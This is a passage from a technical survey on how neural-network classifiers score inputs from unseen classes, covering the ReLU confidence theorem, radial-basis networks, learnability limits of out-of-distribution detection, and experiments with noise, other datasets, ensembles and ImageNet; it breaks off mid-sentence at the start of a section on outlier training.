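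The distribution over score vectors in the table's last row is a Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter per class. The average score for a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means less variation around the average. With parameters (100, 100, 100), each score is usually within 0.03 of 1/3, which represents high confidence that the three classes are equally likely. With (1, 1, 1), the average is also 1/3 for each class, but every possible score vector is equally likely. Malinin and Gales train the network to produce the first kind of output for ambiguous inputs from known classes and the second for out-of-class inputs, so they also need out-of-class training data.

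Their design uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. If each parameter is the exponential of a logit, three logits of 0 give (1, 1, 1) and three logits of 4.6 give about (100, 100, 100). Softmax gives each class a score of 1/3 in both cases.

This answers the tie objection, but not the others. Malinin and Gales justify the flat target for out-of-class inputs by the principle of insufficient reason, which applies the indifference argument to score vectors instead of classes. The target is still the same for a wolf as for a cactus. And if the developers split "dog" into two breeds, a flat distribution over the new score vectors again gives the two breeds together an average score of 1/2.

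## What can be proved about scores far from the training data

Softmax allows uniform scores on an unfamiliar input but doesn't enforce them, so the scores depend on how the logits behave away from the training data. For some kinds of network, this behaviour can be proved without any test inputs. Two well-known results seem to conflict but can both hold, because "far from the training data" means something different in each. A theorem about one common type of network shows that the top score approaches 1 in almost every direction, far enough from the data. Later experiments found that outputs drift towards a cautious default as inputs become less familiar.

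### Scaling an input without limit

Many image classifiers use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The other operations in such a network are mostly weighted sums, averages and maxima. A network made of these operations divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, so the logits are piecewise linear.

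Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove what this implies for an input x multiplied by a growing factor a. The input moves along a straight line away from the origin, the point where every value is zero. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.

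In that last region, the logit for class k is $a\,(v_k \cdot x) + c_k$, where $v_k$ holds the region's weights for the class and $c_k$ is its constant. The constants stay fixed while the other term grows with a. If class k has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, its lead over every other class therefore grows in proportion to a, and its score is

$$p_k(ax) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-a\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (c_k - c_j)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad \text{as } a \to \infty.$$

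Suppose two classes have logits that differ by 0.5a. The top score is about 0.62 at a = 1, 0.92 at a = 5 and 0.99 at a = 10. The score rises because a grows, without any new information about the input.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and that x not point in a direction where two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing such a tie. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the condition on weights, unless its output were constant. A tie between two classes would keep the top score from approaching 1, but the scores would become uniform in the limit only if all K classes tied.

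Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the logits by a constant, but this only makes the effect appear at a larger a. With a divisor of 10, the gap in the example becomes 0.05a, and the top score reaches 0.99 at a = 100 instead of a = 10. Rejecting inputs with low top scores doesn't help either, because these inputs have high top scores.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that use layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard size, or the attention operation in transformers, because neither is piecewise linear. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) claims that a single normalisation layer is enough to keep outputs stable far from the training data. But stable outputs are a weaker property than uniform scores. If the logits stop growing, the top score may settle at 0.6 or at 0.99.

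The theorem needs input values to grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1. Hein and colleagues therefore ran two checks on random noise images. They searched for the smallest scaling factor that gave a top score of 0.999, then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted top scores above 0.95. They compared ordinary networks with networks also trained to give uniform scores on noise and on worst-case alterations of it.

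| Known classes | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, noise-trained | Above 0.95 after clipping, ordinary | Above 0.95 after clipping, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Every network eventually became confident, as the theorem predicts. The extra training usually increased the scaling factor needed for this, though for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the median factor was the same with and without it. The clipped images matter more in practice because they are valid inputs, and ordinary networks were confident on nearly all of them even though the theorem no longer applies. But scaling uniform noise by 10 and clipping it sets about nine in ten pixel values to the maximum, so these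 images are mostly white, and the results on them are little evidence of how a network would score photographs of cacti.

### Networks that do approach uniform scores

High confidence far from the data isn't a property of softmax itself. A radial-basis network computes its logits from distances to the N training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

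Here $w_{kl}$ is the weight of training example l for class k, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from every training example, all the exponentials are close to zero, so the K logits are too, and softmax gives each class a score of about 1/K.

Hein and colleagues also prove how far is far enough. Let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Every score lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

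$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, A = 10 and γ = 1, every score is between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance above 2.16. Making the weights ten times larger raises that distance only to 2.64, because the exponential decays quickly.

This guarantee covers only inputs whose raw values are far from the training data, so it doesn't cover an out-of-class input close to a training example. The limit also depends on the network's design, and is uniform only because the formula has no constant term. If the formula included a constant $b_k$ for each class, the scores far from the data would approach the softmax of those constants. Setting each constant to the logarithm of its class's frequency would make the scores approach the class frequencies.

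### Why training near the known data may not be enough

Developers who want to keep a ReLU network can use outlier training, but no finite set of out-of-class inputs can cover an unlimited space. Some researchers have therefore tried generating inputs just outside the known data, hoping that low confidence there would spread outwards. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) explain why low confidence may not spread this way in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

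Scores far from the training data depend on the weights in the regions that extend to infinity, and training on inputs near the known data only weakly influences those weights. Suppose a two-class network gives equal logits at the edge of the known data, and the gap between them grows by 0.05 for each unit of distance. Across a band of training inputs one unit wide, the top score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 and the KL divergence from uniform never exceeds about 0.0003, so there is almost no error left for training to correct. But if the same slope continues, the gap reaches 5 at 100 units and the top score is 0.99.

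Vernekar and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two dimensions. Their known classes were two round clouds of points centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. They trained a ReLU network to give uniform scores on points just outside the clouds, then tested it on points from a square spanning −50 to 50 on both axes. The network labelled many points far from the clouds very confidently. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, had the same problem less severely.

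When the training points came from the whole square instead, the network learned to separate known from unknown points well. The target of uniform scores was the same both times, so the earlier failure came from what the training points covered. A square is easy to cover, but the number of points needed for similar coverage rises steeply with the number of dimensions, and a small colour image has thousands of dimensions.

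A reject class did better with the limited training points, and the network assigned the distant test points to it. This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, which requires some output to approach 1 but does not require that output to be for a known class. If the reject class has the steepest logit in every outer region, confidence in it grows with distance from the training data, as the developers want. Vernekar and colleagues can't guarantee that training will produce this, and they note that an earlier study of images found a reject class worse than uniform targets. They suspect that the inputs generated for that study did not surround the known data properly. Their own attempt to generate such inputs covered only part of the boundary, even in two dimensions.

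### Outputs that drift towards the class frequencies

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report seemingly opposite behaviour. They suggest that as inputs become less familiar, a network's output tends to move towards a fixed value close to the best constant prediction. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave the same output for every input.

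For a classifier trained with log loss, the best constant prediction is the class frequencies in the training data, which are uniform only when the classes are balanced. With the earlier mix of 80% trucks, 10% dogs and 10% cats, a network whose scores reached these frequencies would have a normalised entropy of only 0.58 and do badly on a test for uniform scores.

The study used eight datasets, six with class labels and two with numerical labels, and included image networks and a language model for product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple model to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. They took the average probability that this model gave to the correct origin of the test inputs, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. For the classifiers, they computed the KL divergence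 from the scores to the class frequencies for each input, then averaged it over the inputs.

Predictions generally moved closer to the best constant prediction as the test sets became less familiar, and this held for three kinds of loss. Kang and colleagues measured the distance for each input separately, so the pattern can't come from averaging confident answers spread over different classes. Some of their illustrations are weaker evidence because they show only average predictions, such as the average over increasingly noisy pictures of cars. The trend also doesn't establish that predictions reach the class frequencies, and it sets no minimum entropy for any single input.

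Most of these inputs belonged to known classes. The image tests included corrupted photographs, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and household objects in different visual styles. Two more datasets used new subtypes of known classes. Kang and colleagues kept only the product reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so this probably exaggerated the drift on that dataset. Because most of the inputs had known labels, the study supports an account of how networks respond to unfamiliar appearance and is only indirectly relevant to unseen classes.

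The proposed mechanism involves biases, the constants that each layer of a network usually adds after multiplying its incoming features by weights. Kang and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar inputs align less well with the weights than those of training inputs do, so the product is smaller, especially in later layers. Because the biases are the same for every input, they make up more of the output as the product shrinks. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

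The scaling example also works in reverse. Suppose a two-class network with equal biases has a logit gap of 5 on a typical training input, which gives a top score of 0.99. If an unfamiliar input produces features one-tenth as strong in the same direction, the gap is 0.5 and the top score is 0.62.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks that predict a mean and a variance, and the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. Shrinking every output would have lowered it, so smaller outputs alone do not explain the networks' behaviour. Measurements of internal features showed similar trends in a larger ImageNet network and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

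Kang and colleagues analyse the mechanism in a simplified two-class ReLU network without biases. Training with very small steps favours solutions with small weights, and in a deep, wide network this makes each layer respond almost entirely to a single direction in its input. They prove that if the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction at some layer, the final output must be small. They hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs meet this condition, and their measurements support this, but they don't prove it. They also prove that if the network has a single bias at the end, the training examples nearest the decision boundary determine it. This bias reflects the class frequencies only if those examples contain roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

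The mechanism breaks down in two cases. In the first, Kang and colleagues used a standard adversarial attack, altering handwritten digits to raise a classifier's loss. The simple model could tell the altered digits from the originals, but the classifier's scores moved away from the class frequencies, and its internal features became larger. The second case was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its outputs towards the constant, whereas speckled noise moved them away and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus strongly display a feature that the network uses.

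The default prediction depends on the loss. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten balanced classes, choosing a class without looking at the input gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction assigns a higher reward to declining than to any class. These networks declined more often as inputs became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined, because their default is the class frequencies, which don't include an option to decline.

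### How both results can hold

The simplified network in Kang and colleagues' theory is itself a ReLU network without biases, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If its output is 0.5 for an unfamiliar input, it is 5 when that input is multiplied by 10. The same network can therefore give small outputs on unfamiliar patterns of ordinary size and very large outputs on magnified ones. The theory avoids this case by limiting inputs to a length of at most 1.

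Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give a geometric account of the difference. Write z for the vector of features that enters the final layer and $w_k$ for that layer's weights for class k. Leaving out the usually small bias, the logit for class k is

$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of z represents how strongly the features are present, and the largest cosine represents how closely their combination matches a known class. Magnifying an input lengthens z and leaves the angles almost unchanged. A new kind of image often shortens z and also turns it away from every known class.

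Pearce and colleagues identify two reasons for this. The first is that later layers respond mainly to features that distinguish the known classes, so an image without those features produces a short vector, and an image with some of them tends to have them in an unusual combination. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* uses the same tendency towards short vectors. The second reason is that training spreads the class weight vectors roughly evenly, as when three classes point 120 degrees apart. This leaves as much room as possible between the classes, where confidence is low.

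To test whether spacing matters, the final weights of a small network were fixed in various arrangements and the rest of the network was trained on three handwritten digits. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% in every arrangement, but the network distinguished digits from pictures of clothing well only when the final weights were evenly spaced or were trained too. Good accuracy on known classes therefore does not guarantee suitable scores on other inputs.

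If one assumes unit-length weights, perfect spacing and equal angles to all the losing classes, the top score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert z \rVert \left(\tfrac{1}{K-1} + \max_k \cos\theta_k\right)\right]}.$$

With ten classes, a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a top score above 0.999. Shortening the vector to 3 lowers the score to 0.70, and also reducing the cosine to 0.4 lowers it to 0.34. Pearce and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and the formula is best used for intuition. It shows why moderate reductions in both length and cosine can remove most of the confidence without making the scores uniform.

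They reply to the ReLU theorem that magnification is the obvious way to create outliers in a two-dimensional plot, but not in images, text or sound, which have bounded values. They also ask whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar. This is a good objection to treating every confident score far from the training data as an error. The proof that networks must fail doesn't apply to inputs with a bounded range, but networks can still fail on them, as the clipped noise and the adversarial digits show.

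Pearce and colleagues also estimated why detection by softmax scores fails. They trained networks on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Detection by entropy gave a mean AUROC of 0.884. Using an estimate of the training data's density in the final feature space instead raised this to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 mainly to unfamiliar inputs falling in high-confidence areas with no training data, together with genuine ties between known classes. They attribute the remaining gap of 0.074 to a perfect score to overlap, where known and unfamiliar inputs have the same final features.

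The 0.074 figure is probably an overestimate, because any error in the density estimate counts as overlap. Still, the confident extrapolation described by the ReLU theorem seems to be a minor cause of failure on these datasets. Overlap is harder to fix, because two inputs with identical final features must receive identical scores. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed almost no overlap, but Pearce and colleagues tested them on different datasets, including satellite images and pets, so pretraining may not be the only reason.

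### What a finite set of test inputs can guarantee

Suppose a classifier gives nearly uniform scores on all 1,000 out-of-class inputs in a test. If the inputs are independent random draws from one source, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of inputs from that source would fail. The guarantee is useful but covers only that source. If the classifier is a ReLU network with unbounded inputs, the ReLU theorem implies that almost any of those 1,000 inputs becomes a confident failure when scaled up far enough.

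A guarantee for other sources needs assumptions about them. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any fixed set of known data, some out-of-class source reduces the detector to random guessing. For example, a source could consist entirely of inputs that the detector accepts as familiar. The detector would catch none of them, so if half of all inputs came from that source, it would be right at most half the time. The result also applies to a rule that treats an input as unfamiliar when its normalised entropy exceeds 0.9. However, the source that defeats a given detector may be very unusual, and the proof doesn't show how likely it is to occur in practice.

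Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that if known-class and out-of-class inputs may overlap, no training procedure that sees only known-class examples can approach the best possible detector for every possible set of out-of-class inputs. The best decision for an input that could come from either group depends on how common out-of-class inputs are, and the training data don't contain that information.

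Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even without overlap if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors have limited flexibility in a technical sense. For detectors built from fully connected networks, learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per value, so meeting it means little in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

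*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result for groups that don't overlap. It shows that learning is still impossible in general even with no limit on the detector's flexibility and with the number of training examples allowed to depend on the data. Any finite sample of dog photographs is consistent with many different boundaries between dogs and everything else, and a detector can't be right for all of them. If a share α of inputs is out-of-class, no procedure can keep its expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every case. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are out-of-class and 9% when a tenth are, which is only slightly better than the 10% error rate from accepting every input in the latter case.

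Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection can work under certain assumptions. If every out-of-class input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible known-class input, a detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all known-class inputs. If the known-class data also have a known maximum extent, they can say in advance how many examples are enough. Limits on how sharply the density of either group can change allow similar guarantees without a fixed gap.

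These theorems concern learning a detector from known-class examples alone, so they don't directly cover tests of a finished classifier on a finite test set. But the same difficulty arises when someone extends a test result to new sources, because the guarantee then depends on a property, such as τ, that the test can't establish. The smallest distance between known-class and out-of-class examples in the test can be larger than the true gap but never smaller, so using it as τ could make a detector accept inputs it should reject.

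## Experiments on classifiers trained in the ordinary way

Researchers have to measure how a particular network scores a particular set of photographs, because a proof can't give those scores. The networks described here learned only from labelled examples of their known classes, without out-of-class inputs or uniform scores as a training target. Most of the measurements date from 2014 to 2023 and are now of historical interest, since the networks were small by today's standards.

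### Random noise

Noise is the simplest test input because it cannot contain an example of a known class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it to represent what they called the rubbish class, meaning inputs that a person would not place in any of the training classes. They wanted a softmax classifier to produce a "high-entropy (nearly uniform) distribution over the classes", and a classifier with separate yes/no outputs to keep every output close to zero.

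The experiments tested classifiers of handwritten digits on 10,000 noise images, with each image's 784 pixel values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image counted as an error if any class scored above 0.5. A CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on a separate set of 1,000 noise images. Most of the classifiers were maxout networks, which resemble ReLU networks except that each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

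| Known classes | Classifier | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 0.928 |
| Digits | Maxout network with yes/no outputs | 68% | 0.879 |
| Digits | Softmax on weighted sums of pixels | 59.8% | 0.708 |
| Digits | Radial-basis network | 0% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network with softmax | 93.4% | 0.844 |

Even the classifier with no hidden layers failed on most of the noise, so depth alone doesn't cause the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the classifiers' nearly linear response to their inputs, which all of them share except the radial-basis network.

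The 0.5 rule is lenient. With ten classes, a uniform score is 0.1 for each class, but a classifier that gives 0.5 to each of two digits and 0 to the other eight would still pass, with a normalised entropy of only 0.30. The error rates are therefore a lower bound on how often the scores were far from uniform. Even the 40% of noise images on which the simplest classifier passed may have had quite uneven scores.

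The radial-basis network also achieved its perfect result without uniform scores. In another test, Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to mislead the same kind of network, and its mean confidence on the ones it got wrong was 1.2%. Ten scores that add up to one can't all be below 10%, so this network's scores can't have been required to add up to one. It passed the noise test by giving every digit a low score, which is correct for yes/no outputs but impossible with softmax. Its mean confidence on ordinary test digits was also only 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a unit that responds only near one point avoids false alarms but generalises poorly.

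The wrong answers on noise were also unevenly distributed. The digit network with softmax labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none of them "8". The CIFAR-10 network labelled 49.7% of its false positives as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Given these figures, the normalised entropy of the label counts is at most 0.79 for digits and 0.60 for CIFAR-10. Both networks therefore fail the test on noise even under the more lenient method of counting labels over many inputs, which made some of the digit networks of Ahn and colleagues look nearly uniform.

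Noise can be altered so that the network assigns it even to classes missing from that list. Goodfellow and colleagues altered fresh noise images with a single step in the direction that most raised the score of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This succeeded every time for trucks, although the network had never classified unaltered noise as a truck. The success rate was 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class, and averaged 75.3% over all ten classes.

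They also trained a maxout network that made no errors on plain noise, without losing accuracy on digits, but the same kind of single step still fooled it. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will handle inputs that differ even slightly from the noise in the test.

Another reason for caution is that this noise doesn't look much like image data. About two thirds of its values fall outside the digit images' pixel range of 0 to 1. Part of the confidence may come from these large input values, as in the ReLU theorem.

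Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) repeated the experiment with a different digit classifier, a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units. Its mean top score was 0.91 on Gaussian noise and 0.83 on uniform noise. Their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks both had a mean top score of 0.77 on Gaussian noise. The uniform score is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, so if the networks' scores had been close to uniform, the top score would have been much lower with 100 classes.

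### Pictures from other datasets

Few users send random noise to a classifier, and real pictures contain edges, strokes and textures that a network may have learned to use. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also tested their networks on pictures from other datasets.

| Known classes | Test pictures | Mean top score | Highest possible mean normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten characters | 0.86 | 0.31 |
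| Digits | Printed letters | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The last column gives the highest mean entropy possible for each mean top score. Entropy reaches this maximum when every picture has the same top score and the other classes share the remainder equally. Real scores rarely meet both conditions, so the true values were probably lower. The scores could not have been close to uniform on average in any of the five tests.

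Printed letters got a slightly higher mean top score than random noise, 0.92 against 0.91. The networks' top scores on pictures from unseen classes were also about as high as on known-class examples that they misclassified, where the mean was 0.86 for digits, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 for CIFAR-100.

The scene photographs are a weaker test than the letters. CIFAR-100 has classes for mountains, forests, bridges and castles, so some of the scenes probably show known classes, and a high score is correct for those. Even the letters differ from the digits in style as well as in class, so a low score on them could be due to the style.

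Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) ran the digit-to-letter test on networks with three layers of 200 units and compared two ways of combining several predictions for the same input.

One method was an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and see the training data in different orders. The other, MC-dropout, runs the input through a single network many times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and averages the results.

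Ensembles and MC-dropout both gave low entropy on ordinary test digits. On letters, entropy rose much faster with the number of networks in the ensemble than with the number of MC-dropout passes, and MC-dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The same contrast appeared when networks trained on digits from photographs of house numbers were tested on CIFAR-10 objects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on only the dog images in ImageNet and found that entropy on other objects rose with the size of the ensemble.

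They then checked whether these differences would matter to a user by mixing digits with letters and letting the classifier answer only when its top score exceeded a threshold. Every answer on a letter is wrong, so accuracy should rise with the threshold if letters get low scores. With MC-dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because some letters got scores as high as those of digits, while the ensembles were much more accurate.

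### Why averaging raises entropy

The entropy gained by averaging depends on how much the networks disagree. Write $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the score vectors that M networks give to one input, and $\bar p$ for their average. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first sum is the average entropy of the individual networks, and the second is their disagreement, as defined earlier. KL divergence is never negative, so the entropy of the averaged scores is at least as high as the networks' average entropy, and the two are equal only if all the networks give identical scores.

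For example, suppose we give five digit networks a letter, and each assigns 0.9 to one digit and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. Each vector has a normalised entropy of 0.24. If the top digit is "3" for all five, the average is the same vector, so its entropy is also 0.24. If the top digit is "3" for three networks, "5" for one and "8" for one, the average assigns 0.54 to "3" and 0.19 each to "5" and "8", and normalised entropy rises to 0.57.

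Averaging works as a test for unfamiliar inputs because training makes the networks agree on digits but not on letters. The training data doesn't determine whether a "K" is more like a 4 or an 8, so each network's answer depends on chance. The method fails when an unseen input has a feature that every network has learned in the same way, as with the letter "I" and some forms of "J", which resemble a 1.

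The gain is also limited because the disagreement term can't exceed ln M. Five fully confident networks can therefore raise normalised entropy to at most 0.70 with ten known classes and 0.23 with 1,000. To produce uniform scores, an ensemble of fully confident networks would need at least as many networks as classes, with their choices spread evenly across them. An ensemble of ordinary size can't produce uniform scores for ImageNet unless its individual networks already spread their scores.

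The same formula applies to MC-dropout. Its runs all use one network's weights, so they probably disagree less than separately trained networks do, which would explain why entropy rises more slowly. Neither method trains any individual network to be less confident. A developer who deploys only one of the five digit networks in the example gets a score of 0.9 for some digit instead of the safer average.

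### Classes held out of the same collection

Testing on held-out classes largely avoids differences in style between the training and test inputs. In their tests on text, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a linear classifier for newsgroup posts and small neural networks for two collections of news stories.

| Collection | Known subjects | Held-out subjects | Uniform score | Mean top score, held-out | Mean top score, known but misclassified |
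|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 15 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| News stories, 8 subjects | 6 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| News stories, 52 subjects | 40 | 12 | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

All three classifiers gave scores far from uniform on inputs from unseen classes. The classifier with 40 known subjects had the lowest mean top score, 0.47, but this was about 19 times the uniform score, the largest ratio of the three. The newsgroup classifier was more confident on posts about unseen subjects than on posts it misclassified from known subjects. A rule that accepted those misclassified posts as familiar would therefore also have accepted many posts about unseen subjects.

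The top scores in the digit experiment of Ahn and colleagues (2020) were often extremely high, but their histogram combined networks with different numbers of known classes. Their configurations require 45 networks for pairs of digits, nine for sets of four, five for sets of six and three for sets of eight, which add up to the 62 networks they tested.

If those were the networks in the histogram, about four fifths of its results came from classifiers with only two known digits, whose top score can't fall below 0.5. The extremely high scores are clear failures for any number of classes, but the histogram is less useful for estimating how often the networks came close to passing.

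In *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles*, El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) reported average entropies for a simpler case. They removed every 4 from the training data, trained networks on the other nine digits and measured entropy on three sets of images, repeating the experiment ten times for each of four methods. The figures below are for ensembles like those of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, with normalised values calculated assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms.

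| Test images | Mean entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The nine known digits, from the training set | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Handwritten 4s | 0.180 | 0.08 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.706 | 0.32 |

Entropy was lowest on known digits and highest on clothing, as one would hope. The value for the missing digit, 0.08, is very close to total confidence, although it is 15 times that for the known digits, which seems like a success by the relative standard. A single score vector with an entropy of 0.180 has a top score of about 0.96 or 0.97. The other three methods gave similar results, with entropies between 0.180 and 0.193 on the missing digit and between 0.66 and 0.71 on clothing.

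The images of known digits came from the training set, and networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on. New images of the nine digits would probably have had higher entropy, which would narrow the gap.

El-Laham and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each network's prediction separately and then took the mean. This leaves out the disagreement term in the formula above, so the entropy of the ensemble's averaged scores may have been higher than this mean. However, the figures fairly describe how one ordinary network behaves.

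A handwritten 4 often looks like a 9, so it is reasonable for a network to favour "9" somewhat, as it would be to favour "dog" for a wolf. A mean top score near 0.96 would be much harder to defend if a user reads it as the probability that the image shows a 9. The experiment holds out only one digit, so it can't show how much of the confidence depends on this resemblance. Removing each digit in turn would help settle that, and recording the second-highest scores would show whether the networks spread the remaining score sensibly.

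### Unseen classes in ImageNet

Recognizing digits is a small and easy problem, and a network trained on only nine or ten of them may not learn to detect much else in an image. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) describes a far larger test, with 266 ImageNet classes as known classes and another 266 as unseen ones. Because all the images came from ImageNet, a network couldn't separate the two groups by using differences between datasets.

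To choose the classes, they used an existing image network to compute an average feature vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups until only two remained. The known classes came from one group and the unseen classes from the other. This makes a class and its closest relative less likely to end up on opposite sides, so although the test controls the source of the images, it doesn't focus on the classes that are hardest to tell apart, such as two breeds of dog.

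The main network was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, which labelled 76% of known-class test images correctly. The entropy cut-off was the value that 95% of known-class validation images fell below. Only 38.2% of unseen-class images rose above it. The other 61.8% had entropies in the range the network normally produced for known classes. The AUROC was 0.869, which can look reassuring even when the network misses most unseen-class images at this cut-off.

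An ensemble of five networks raised accuracy on known classes to 78% but flagged 37.5% of the unseen images, which is no better than one network, given the variation between training runs. This does not necessarily contradict the digit-to-letter result, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured entropy itself, whereas Belghazi and Lopez-Paz compared it with a cut-off that they recalculated for the ensemble. Averaging also raises entropy on known images about which the networks disagree, so it probably raised the cut-off too. With 266 known classes, disagreement among five networks can add at most 0.29 to normalised entropy.

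Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried many alternatives to ordinary training, none of which changed the picture much:

- Softer training labels, which discourage scores close to 1, lowered the share of flagged images to 31.8%.
- Temperature scaling gave 35.9%, even though it improves the fit between scores and accuracy on known classes.
- A network trained to label several images at once, and then shown copies of a single image, did best at 40.3%.
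- The disagreement between ensemble members, used alone as a signal, did worse than the entropy of their averaged scores.

The first result is a little surprising, since softer labels lower the top scores. But they lower them on known images too, and detection doesn't improve if both groups become less certain together. This is a good reason to report entropies as well as detection rates, since a network could have nearly uniform scores on unseen classes and still have a low detection rate if it were equally unsure about known ones.

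They also tried a network whose logits shrink towards zero as the internal values that produce them grow, so that softmax would approach uniform scores far from the data. They could not make it competitive with the others on a problem of this size. So the earlier success of a radial-basis network on digits and noise is weak evidence that such designs are a practical fix for large image classifiers.

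### Newer measurements

Two results from 2026, described earlier, fit the older pattern. The polarimetric materials classifier was confident on random inputs, and some training runs in *Generative Cross-Entropy* gave confident labels to house numbers. The difference between runs in the second result makes the older experiments harder to interpret, because most of them give little information about how much a single network's scores depend on its random starting point.

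Neither result comes from a large current image model, and random inputs are not the same as unseen classes, so these results do not settle how the newest networks behave. Larger networks may do better, since Belghazi and Lopez-Paz found that a ResNet-50 flagged a much larger share of unseen images than the smaller ResNet-18. But a larger network can flag more unseen images simply by becoming more certain about known classes, which lowers the cut-off, without making its scores on unseen classes any flatter. Testing this on current models would require the number of known classes and the mean entropy or top score for known and unseen classes separately.

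## Experiments that train classifiers toward uniform scores

Outlier training adds out-of-class inputs to the training set, with uniform scores as their target. This makes the scores on many unfamiliar inputs much more even, usually without lowering accuracy on the known classes. It helps less with inputs that closely resemble known classes, and poorly chosen training outliers can make results worse. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards.

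### The loss and its gradient

The combined loss has two parts:

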